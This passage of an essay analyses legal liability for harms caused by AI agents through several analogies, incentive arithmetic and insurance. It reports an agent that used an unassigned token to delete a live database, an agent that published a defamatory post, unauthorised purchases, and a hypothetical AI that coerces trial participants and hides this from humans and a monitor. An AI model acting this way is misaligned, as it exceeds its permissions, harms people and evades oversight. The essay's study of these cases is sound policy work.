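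The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume and searched for a token that would let it do so. According to a summary on bubbles.town, the token it found was meant for adding and removing web domains but could also be used to delete live storage. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and it kept the backups in the volume the agent deleted. The agent listed the safety rules it had broken when it was asked to explain itself.

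PocketOS was both the deployer and the main victim, which weakens its claim under every analogy. If the agent is treated like a dog, PocketOS is like an owner bitten by their own dog. It could recover under the animal rules only if Cursor or Anthropic were also a keeper. English law lets one keeper sue another. In *Flack v Hudson*, a woman died after the horse she was riding took fright at farm machinery. The Court of Appeal held the horse's owner liable even though she was also a keeper, because the owner had known about the horse's fear without her knowing. PocketOS would therefore want to show that a supplier knew the agent used stray tokens and had not told its customers.

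Under the employee analogy, PocketOS would do best if a court treated one of its suppliers as the agent's employer, as happened to the Liverpool harbour authority that hired out a crane with its driver. The supplier would then be liable for the agent's mistake, even to PocketOS, which had hired the agent.

The contract would probably limit that claim. Unlike the man injured by the crane, PocketOS had agreed to its suppliers' terms. If those terms capped damages at a year's fees, for example, and PocketOS paid $40 a month, it could recover at most $480 for the loss of its database, unless a court or a statute such as the proposed AI LEAD Act struck down the cap. American courts also tend to let contracts govern financial losses between businesses. So the employee analogy, which most helps a stranger such as the photographer, might help PocketOS very little.

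Under the rule for parents, liability depends on who knew of the dangerous habit and could have controlled it. Anthropic could retrain the model, and Cursor could change how its tool handled dangerous commands. If either had seen the agent use tokens it had not been given, PocketOS would have a reasonable argument against that company, subject to the same contracts. But PocketOS also left a powerful token where its agent could find it, like the father who kept a pistol in a drawer.

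PocketOS's own fault would reduce any damages. In California, a claimant who was 70% to blame can still recover 30% of the loss, but in most American states a claimant who was mostly to blame gets nothing. PocketOS could reply that it had given the agent explicit safety rules, and that a token for managing domains should not have been able to delete a database.

That reply is mostly about Railway. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane also put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decisions. He noted that Railway had been promoting AI coding agents to its customers. None of the four analogies covers Railway, a hosting company whose only part was to make deletion too easy, because it was not the agent's keeper, employer, parent or owner. A claim against it would rest on its contract with PocketOS or on ordinary negligence,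 as a claim about the unlocked valves on the Brooklyn dock would have.

Treating the agent as a corporation would achieve the least. If PocketOS had set up and funded a company for its agent, any damages would come from money PocketOS had supplied. The result would change only if Cursor or Anthropic had funded the company.

The analogies disagree more sharply about the rental firms, which lost access to their bookings through no fault of their own. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that disrupted their work as well. Leaving aside their contracts with PocketOS, and assuming that the law covers financial loss, a rental firm might get:

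- nothing from PocketOS under the one-bite rule, if PocketOS had no reason to expect such behaviour
- full compensation from PocketOS under the employee rule, even if PocketOS had been careful, because a careful clerk would not have deleted the database
- compensation under the parental rule from whichever company had known of the danger and failed to act
- whatever was in the agent's account under the corporate rule.

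The contracts would probably matter more in practice, since a rental firm can sue PocketOS for failing to provide the service, subject to any limits in PocketOS's terms.

The published accounts describe repairs and public criticism but no lawsuit. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped to restore data within an hour of joining the online discussion. The recovery would reduce any damages, though PocketOS and its customers still lost more than a day's work.

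### An attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In early 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to its code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that closing the request was routine, because the project requires a human who understands each change. The agent then researched him and published a post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh writes that the post presented invented details as truth. The agent later apologised.

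The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own machines, so no company could simply switch it off. Its operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" and denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. The operator had switched between models from several providers so that no single provider could see everything the agent did. The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. When the agent reported the criticism, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running for six days after the post went up.

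Shambaugh would most naturally sue for defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. American law protects opinions, and calling someone insecure is probably an opinion, so the claim would depend on the invented details.

The employee analogy makes it easiest to hold the operator liable. The agent wrote the post after a setback in its assigned work, and the operator had encouraged it to blog and to respond however it wanted. A human assistant who made up facts about a stranger in those circumstances would probably be acting within the scope of employment.

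The rule for parents would also hold the operator responsible, but for a different reason. The operator may not have expected the first attack, but had clear notice after it and could have stopped the agent at any time. The German court that excused the parents of the boy who shared music might have accepted the operator's instruction to be more professional if there had been no concrete signs of trouble, but by then there were.

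Animal law fits badly because its strict liability rules do not cover harm to reputation in the United States. If a legislature extended them, the operator would invoke the first-bite rule, under which owners are not strictly liable until they have reason to know their animal is dangerous. Shambaugh could reply that anyone who tells an agent not to stand down has reason to know it may attack people, as does the owner of a dog trained to be aggressive.

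None of this helps Shambaugh find the operator. He writes that whoever deploys an agent is responsible in theory, but that in practice it is impossible to find out whose computer it runs on. A claim against a developer would be little easier, because the operator kept changing models and Shambaugh would first have to establish which one had written the post.

Identifying whoever ran the agent is probably not impossible in this case. An American claimant can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order companies to hand over account records, although courts often want evidence that the claim has merit before they unmask an anonymous speaker. GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its code, may have login records, and a provider of commercial models may have billing details. The search would cost money and might lead only to a false name or to an open model running on somebody's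 own machine.

Weinstock's framework classes this agent as a fox, which has no owner. But the agent did have an owner, so it was closer to a dog without a collar. Of the four analogies, only the corporate one might provide a way to identify that owner. If GitHub accepted only agents that belonged to a registered company, Shambaugh could claim against the company's funds, and the register would identify the company's owner. But somebody who wanted to hide from model providers would be unlikely to register voluntarily. The scheme would work only if websites turned away unregistered agents and could recognise an agent posing as a person.

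Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account online as a public record. The account is no longer active. The Decoder's report mentions no lawsuit.

### Why the answers diverge

The analogies mostly agree about the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user at once. They would disagree if OpenAI had rented the same model to a small security firm, which then ran the test and ignored the alerts. The firm would be the animal's keeper, and OpenAI might be only its breeder. Either or both could be the employer. The parental rule would depend on which of them had received the warnings and could have stopped the agents. Under the corporate rule, the security firm might have put its agents in a company with almost no money. For the same losses, the choice of analogy would decide whether Hugging Face could collect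 from OpenAI or only from the security firm.

Shambaugh would still need to name a defendant under any rule about who pays. A legislature could require model providers to keep records linking each agent to a customer, and let victims obtain them through a court. Those records would identify many anonymous operators who rely on commercial models, but not someone who runs an open model at home.

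## Which rule gives a developer the strongest reason to make agents safe?

Suppose a developer is about to rent an agent to a retailer for one job, moving several years of customer records. There is a 1% chance that the agent will destroy strangers' files and cause a $10 million loss. The developer could spend $50,000 on trial runs to test whether the agent uses stray passwords it finds, and retrain it if it does. That would cut the chance of a loss to 0.2%. These figures are invented.

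The expected harm, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, is $100,000 without testing and $20,000 with it. Testing is worth doing because it costs $50,000 and prevents $80,000 of expected harm.

A developer that cares only about money will compare the $50,000 cost of testing with what testing saves it in damages. Testing saves it $80,000 if it has to pay for the whole loss, but only $40,000 if it has to pay for half, in which case it won't test. It will test only if it bears more than 62.5% of the loss ($50,000 divided by $80,000).

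### Six rules and one test

| Rule | Expected damages without testing | Expected damages with testing | Saving | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the whole loss | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, if courts can see who tested | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, if victims can prove carelessness 30% of the time | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 | No |
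| Free first bite for each version, with one job per version | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Strict liability, with the retailer reimbursing the developer in full | $0 | $0 | $0 | Only if the retailer pays more for a tested agent |
| Strict liability for a separate company with $1 million | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | No |

In the table, negligence gives developers the strongest reason to make agents safe if courts have perfect information. American judges often use Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which defendants are careless if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. Skipping a $50,000 test that would prevent $80,000 of expected harm is therefore careless, and a developer who does so must pay for all the harm its agent causes but would owe nothing if it had run the test.

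Courts rarely have that information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that AI's complexity can make the facts so unclear that a victim cannot prove carelessness even when the defendant probably made a mistake. In this example, victims of untested agents would have to win more than half their cases before testing paid for itself. If courts were so confused that developers who tested lost as often as those who didn't, both would have to lose more than 62.5% of the time for testing to pay for itself. *Acting with AI* and the UK taskforce both support a partial remedy, which is for courts not to treat missing records as neutral when the defendant controlled them.

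A free first bite for each version removes the incentive to test if each version does only one job. More realistically, a developer might use a version for 100 such jobs before replacing it. If the risks are independent, 100 untested jobs cause $10 million of losses on average, but the developer pays only about $3.7 million because the first loss is free. Testing every job would cost $5 million and save about $3.5 million in damages, so the developer still wouldn't test. If the record carried over to new versions, so that only one loss in 1,000 jobs was free, testing would cost $50 million and save about $79 million. This is a strong reason to attach a bad record to a line of models and keep it there after an update.

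### Indemnity clauses and small companies

An indemnity clause that makes the retailer cover at least 37.5% of the loss is enough to stop the developer from testing. In theory, a retailer that takes on the whole risk would pay up to $80,000 more for a tested agent, so the developer would still test. But Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that experiments have not confirmed that people bargain this smoothly, and a developer can't fully inform customers about an agent it can't fully predict.

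Many customers, like the furniture shop, have to accept standard terms. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that courts threw out blanket disclaimers of liability for physical products decades ago, but have mostly let them stand for software.

An indemnity protects the developer only up to the amount the customer can pay. If the retailer has $500,000, the developer still has to pay the victims the remaining $9.5 million, so it still has a reason to test, though the clause would ruin the retailer. A large bank could pay in full, but it could also insist on seeing the test results before signing. The clause weakens the developer's reason to test most when the customer has enough money or insurance to pay but doesn't know how to check the agent.

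A separate company with $1 million has little reason to test under any rule, because it can't lose more than it has. Testing reduces its chance of losing that money by 0.8 percentage points, which is worth $8,000. Testing would be worth its cost only if the company had more than $6.25 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) mentions a small effect in the other direction. If a company may go bankrupt, the money it spends on safety might otherwise have gone to its victims, so safety costs it slightly less than it seems to. Here the difference is about $100.

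### How much to use agents

Economists distinguish the level of care, which is how carefully people do something, from the level of activity, which is how much of it they do. For a driver, care includes keeping to the speed limit, and activity is the number of miles driven. A developer's activity is how many jobs its agents do and how risky those jobs are.

Suppose the retailer would gain $60,000 by using the agent instead of its own staff, and pays the developer that amount. Testing costs $50,000 and still leaves $20,000 of expected harm, so the job's total cost of $70,000 exceeds its benefit and it should not go ahead. Under negligence, the developer takes the job anyway because it owes nothing for harm that occurs despite the testing. It keeps $10,000, while strangers bear the $20,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer faces the full $70,000 and turns the job down.

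A court could in principle find it careless to have taken the job at all, but courts seldom consider this. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people.

Under a negligence rule, victims bear the harm that occurs despite reasonable care. This matters more for AI agents than for products that careful makers can make nearly harmless, because more risk remains. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, even though OpenAI had built in a safeguard against unapproved purchases. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, uses the case to show that agents can cause harm without anyone being grossly negligent.

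Strict liability also gives developers a reason to invent better precautions. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that negligence only pushes companies to adopt well-established methods, and that no such method yet exists for making very capable AI reliably safe. A new training method that halved the remaining risk, from 0.2% to 0.1%, would prevent $10,000 of expected harm per job, or $10 million over 1,000 jobs. A strictly liable developer would spend up to $10 million to invent it. A developer that already meets the negligence standard would save nothing, and might prefer that nobody invented the method, since courts could later require it.

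Strict liability is less useful when the customer is the only person at risk. Trout reviews economic models in which customers who know the dangers pay more for safer products, which gives sellers some of the same incentive as liability. The photographer had no such influence over safety.

### Deployers need a reason to be careful too

If the developer pays for all the harm an agent causes, the deployer has too little financial reason to prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accidents to the companies that supply and use AI. When several parties can each reduce the harm, one that bears none of the loss will tend to spend too little on prevention.

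Suppose the retailer has given its agent far more permissions than it needs. This adds a separate 0.1% chance of a $10 million loss, or $10,000 of expected harm, which the developer's testing can't reduce. The retailer could remove the extra permissions for $2,000 of staff time, but it has no financial reason to do so if only the developer pays for the loss.

Dividing the damages equally, as between the two employers in *Viasystems*, would fix this, but the developer would stop testing because testing would save it only $40,000. A split of 70% to the developer and 30% to the retailer works, because testing then saves the developer $56,000 and removing the permissions saves the retailer $3,000. But no fixed split works in every case. If removing the permissions cost $4,000, the retailer would have to bear more than 40% of the loss and the developer more than 62.5%, which is more than 100%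 in total.

Herbosch proposes a better rule, under which developers are strictly liable and deployers are liable for negligence. A retailer that carelessly left the permissions in place would have to pay for the loss they caused, so it would have the full $10,000 at stake, and the developer would still have its full $80,000 at stake. Courts would have to work out which fault caused the loss, but permissions are much easier to inspect than a model's training, so negligence is a more workable rule for the retailer than for the developer. Herbosch would also expect more of deployers as they learn more about an agent's limits, which gives developers a reason to disclose those limits.

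*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions that divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, though only in discrimination claims. These shares may not be very accurate. The same paper cites Best and Donohue's finding that juries were less likely to put more than half the blame on victims in states where victims who are mostly to blame get nothing than in states that only reduce their damages. Other differences between the states could explain this, but it suggests that jurors may choose percentages with the outcome in mind.

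The same reasoning applies to users who choose their agent's task and settings. An office manager who tells an agent to ignore every warning should face some consequence, although a disciplinary meeting may influence the manager more than a share of a $10 million judgment.

### Would strict liability stop useful products?

A developer can't always charge for the good its agents do. Herbosch gives the example of AI tools for drug research, which may help future patients who never pay the developer. If the developer pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit, it may turn down work that would leave society better off.

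To illustrate with the same figures, suppose a research job earns the developer $60,000 and also brings $30,000 of benefits to future patients. The job should go ahead, because its total benefit of $90,000 exceeds its total cost, including testing, of $70,000. Under strict liability the developer refuses it, because it would bear the full $70,000 cost but earn only $60,000.

Reducing the developer's liability would be a poor way to get it to take the job. If the developer had to pay only half of any loss, its cheapest choice would be to skip the testing and accept $50,000 of expected damages. It would take the job and make $10,000, but the work would cause $100,000 of expected harm for $90,000 of benefit. A $15,000 subsidy combined with full liability works better because the developer would then take the job and test the agent. Weil and Herbosch both see a role for subsidies, and Herbosch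 also suggests insurance schemes that spread part of the harm across society. But a government would have to identify the projects with large public benefits, which is difficult because every developer will claim to run one.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, makes a different objection to strict liability in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. Many accident victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. Geistfeld argues that strict liability would make companies buy a great deal of insurance that duplicates it, and the public would pay for this through higher prices. Strict liability could therefore leave people worse off even if it made AI somewhat safer.

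Geistfeld's argument is good for injuries to people with health insurance, but less convincing for the photographer, who may have no insurance against losing four years of work to somebody else's software. A victim's own insurance also gives the developer no reason to test, unless the insurer can recover the money from the developer. The argument probably supports treating different kinds of loss differently more than it supports negligence for everything.

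### Can negligence handle AI agents?

Herbosch rejects the common claim that AI's unpredictability defeats existing law. Like the Singapore paper, Herbosch relies on the rule that only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. Negligence law can also require developers to measure how often their agents fail, warn customers and keep logs. Where the cause of a harm is uncertain, courts can draw on medical law, which has long dealt with that problem.

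But Herbosch's ideal rule for developers is strict liability rather than negligence, with exceptions for harm that results from a deployer's informed and voluntary choice and for agents with large benefits to the public. Herbosch accepts that negligence may not discourage people from doing too much of something dangerous. The claim that negligence can handle AI agents therefore means that courts can apply it without a new legal system, which is probably true, but not that it would make developers spend the right amount on safety.

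The ordinary standard of proof can let a careless developer escape liability even when the evidence is good. A victim has to show that carelessness more likely than not caused the loss. In the original example this is easy, because testing would have prevented 80% of the losses. But suppose a $10,000 check would prevent 40% of them. Every developer should do it, because it would save $40,000 in expected harm. Yet no victim could show that the check would probably have prevented their loss, so a developer who skipped it would never have to pay.

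Herbosch discusses two remedies from medical cases and earlier European proposals. A court could award damages for a lost chance. Each victim here would then receive 40% of the loss, and a developer who skipped a $10,000 check would face $40,000 in expected damages. The law could instead shift the burden of proof to the developer.

Herbosch's other suggestions would change product liability. Courts could treat inadequate training as a manufacturing defect, which would often make the developer strictly liable. When courts ask whether a safer alternative design existed, they could also consider a design without AI, at least where people used to do the job. They could then ask whether the developer or retailer should have used an agent at all, which is usually not considered in negligence claims. This comparison would also move courts a long way towards strict liability, even if they didn't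 call it that.

### Near misses and punitive damages

Some of the losses that people fear from AI are larger than any company could pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $10 million. A developer worth $20 billion can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $200,000, and it might reject a $1 million precaution that would eliminate the risk.

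Weil would make developers pay for such risks when something smaller goes wrong. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from the humans in charge and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. A court would award them $10 million in ordinary compensation.

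The court would then estimate how much worse the harm could have been. If it found a 0.2% chance that the system would have caused a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $2 billion. Each participant would receive an extra $20 million in punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish or deter a defendant. The developer and the drug company would thus pay for the risk they took before a catastrophe could make them insolvent.

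The sum is right if there is one catastrophe for every 500 near misses of this kind. If 0.2% is instead the risk each time a company deploys the system, and only one deployment in ten produces a near miss that anyone discovers, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect. Weil recognises that the proposal depends on how common warning shots are. With 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest amount a company could insure, but with ten they could cover only up to ten times that amount.

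Existing law is a large obstacle to punitive damages for harm caused by AI. They normally require malice or recklessness, which victims could seldom prove. Courts also worry that very large awards are unfair to defendants, and in Weil's example the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. State courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, as Weil proposes, but neither could override a constitutional limit on the size of awards.

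Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Weil replies that any policy on catastrophic risk relies on such estimates, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. That is true, but a regulator can revise a rule based on a bad estimate, whereas paying a mistaken $2 billion judgment may put a company out of business.

Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this and proposes that awards depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected. A developer would pay most where precautions against the small harm would also have made the catastrophe less likely. That is the right principle, but the jury would have to estimate another number that nobody knows how to measure.

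Even perfectly set damages wouldn't make companies fund enough basic safety research, because a company's rivals also benefit from its discoveries. Weil would use prizes and government grants to support that research.

### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require the company with $1 million to buy $10 million of insurance. If the insurer set the premium at the expected loss, it would charge $100,000 for an untested agent and $20,000 for a tested one. Testing would save the company $80,000 in premiums, as much as it would save a rich developer in expected damages under full strict liability. Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a model unless it found an insurer to cover it at an affordable price or raised enough capital to cover itself.

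This only works if the insurer can tell whether the company has tested. If it charges every company the same premium, a company that tests spends $50,000 and saves nothing. A no-fault compensation fund, one of the options in Haykel, has the same weakness if developers' contributions don't depend on their safety.

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers will mostly fail to get developers to make AI safer, because they failed to get companies to improve their cybersecurity. Companies kept many cyberattacks secret, so insurers lacked data. Insurers judged clients by long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and they set most premiums by a client's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. They didn't foresee the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and then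 doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. They also supplied lawyers who sometimes kept information about security failures out of the records, which reduced clients' liability but did not prevent attacks.

AI agents may be even harder to insure. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li describes how an agent running on OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Li sees thin records and unpredictable behaviour as the main obstacles to pricing the insurance.

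Cyber insurance has had some success. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, a standard precaution. Insurers could similarly require agents to have narrow permissions and reliable logs, both of which they can check without understanding the model. They would find it harder to judge whether a developer has trained its model well.

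Trout, who works for a company that helps insurers price AI risks, is more hopeful but would make cover compulsory only for catastrophes. Trout would prefer it to come from one specialised insurer that the major developers own together. That insurer could study the risk closely and pay for research that benefits them all. American car insurers already fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because the developer would still be carrying its own risk.

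Trout estimates that commercial insurance is limited to about $20 billion for a single company. Ordinary policies also exclude failures of critical infrastructure, which an AI agent might cause. Compulsory insurance could therefore make a small developer answer for a $10 million loss, and perhaps a $10 billion one, but not a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather start by requiring companies to report incidents. That seems a good idea under any liability rule, since insurers could use the data too, but reports can't replace damages. Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), published on the Institute for Law & AI's website but giving only their authors' views, argue that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the cost of the harms they cause unless they are also liable for them. A company that will never have to pay its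 victims has little reason to insure against harming them.

### Evidence from oil wells and chemical plants

The best evidence that liability changes companies' behaviour comes from other industries. According to the American Economic Association, Texas introduced a law in 2001 that required oil and gas companies to buy insurance for environmental damage beyond what their own assets could cover. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small companies' environmental records then improved substantially. Small companies also produced less, and most of that production moved to larger companies with better records. The law seems to have changed both how carefully companies operated and how much they produced, much as we would expect from the example of the company with $1 million.

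Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a change in the opposite direction. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder, in some parts of the country, to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% relative to those of other subsidiaries. The affected subsidiaries spent less on controlling pollution, but did not produce more. According to slides by Akey and Appel, the increase in emissions came mainly from subsidiaries in weaker financial condition, which are least able to pay damages themselves.

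A study of chemical companies found that each extra layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*. This is weaker evidence because companies with dirtier businesses may have had other reasons to add layers.

The evidence on product liability is less clear. Trout reports that more liability has sometimes encouraged innovation and sometimes discouraged it, and has sometimes had little or no effect on safety. Many manufacturers already face pressure to protect their reputations and keep their customers, so liability may have added less pressure. Pollution is probably the closer comparison for the photographer's case, since the people who live near a chemical plant usually aren't its customers either.

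None of these studies measured what AI developers spend on safety. The Texas and Supreme Court studies are mainly about whether companies can avoid paying, so they support insurance and capital requirements more than they support choosing strict liability over negligence. The case for strict liability depends more on how hard it is to prove what a developer did, and on the harm that careful developers still cause. If developers had to publish their safety spending, researchers could test part of that case by comparing the figures before and after a state adopts strict liability.
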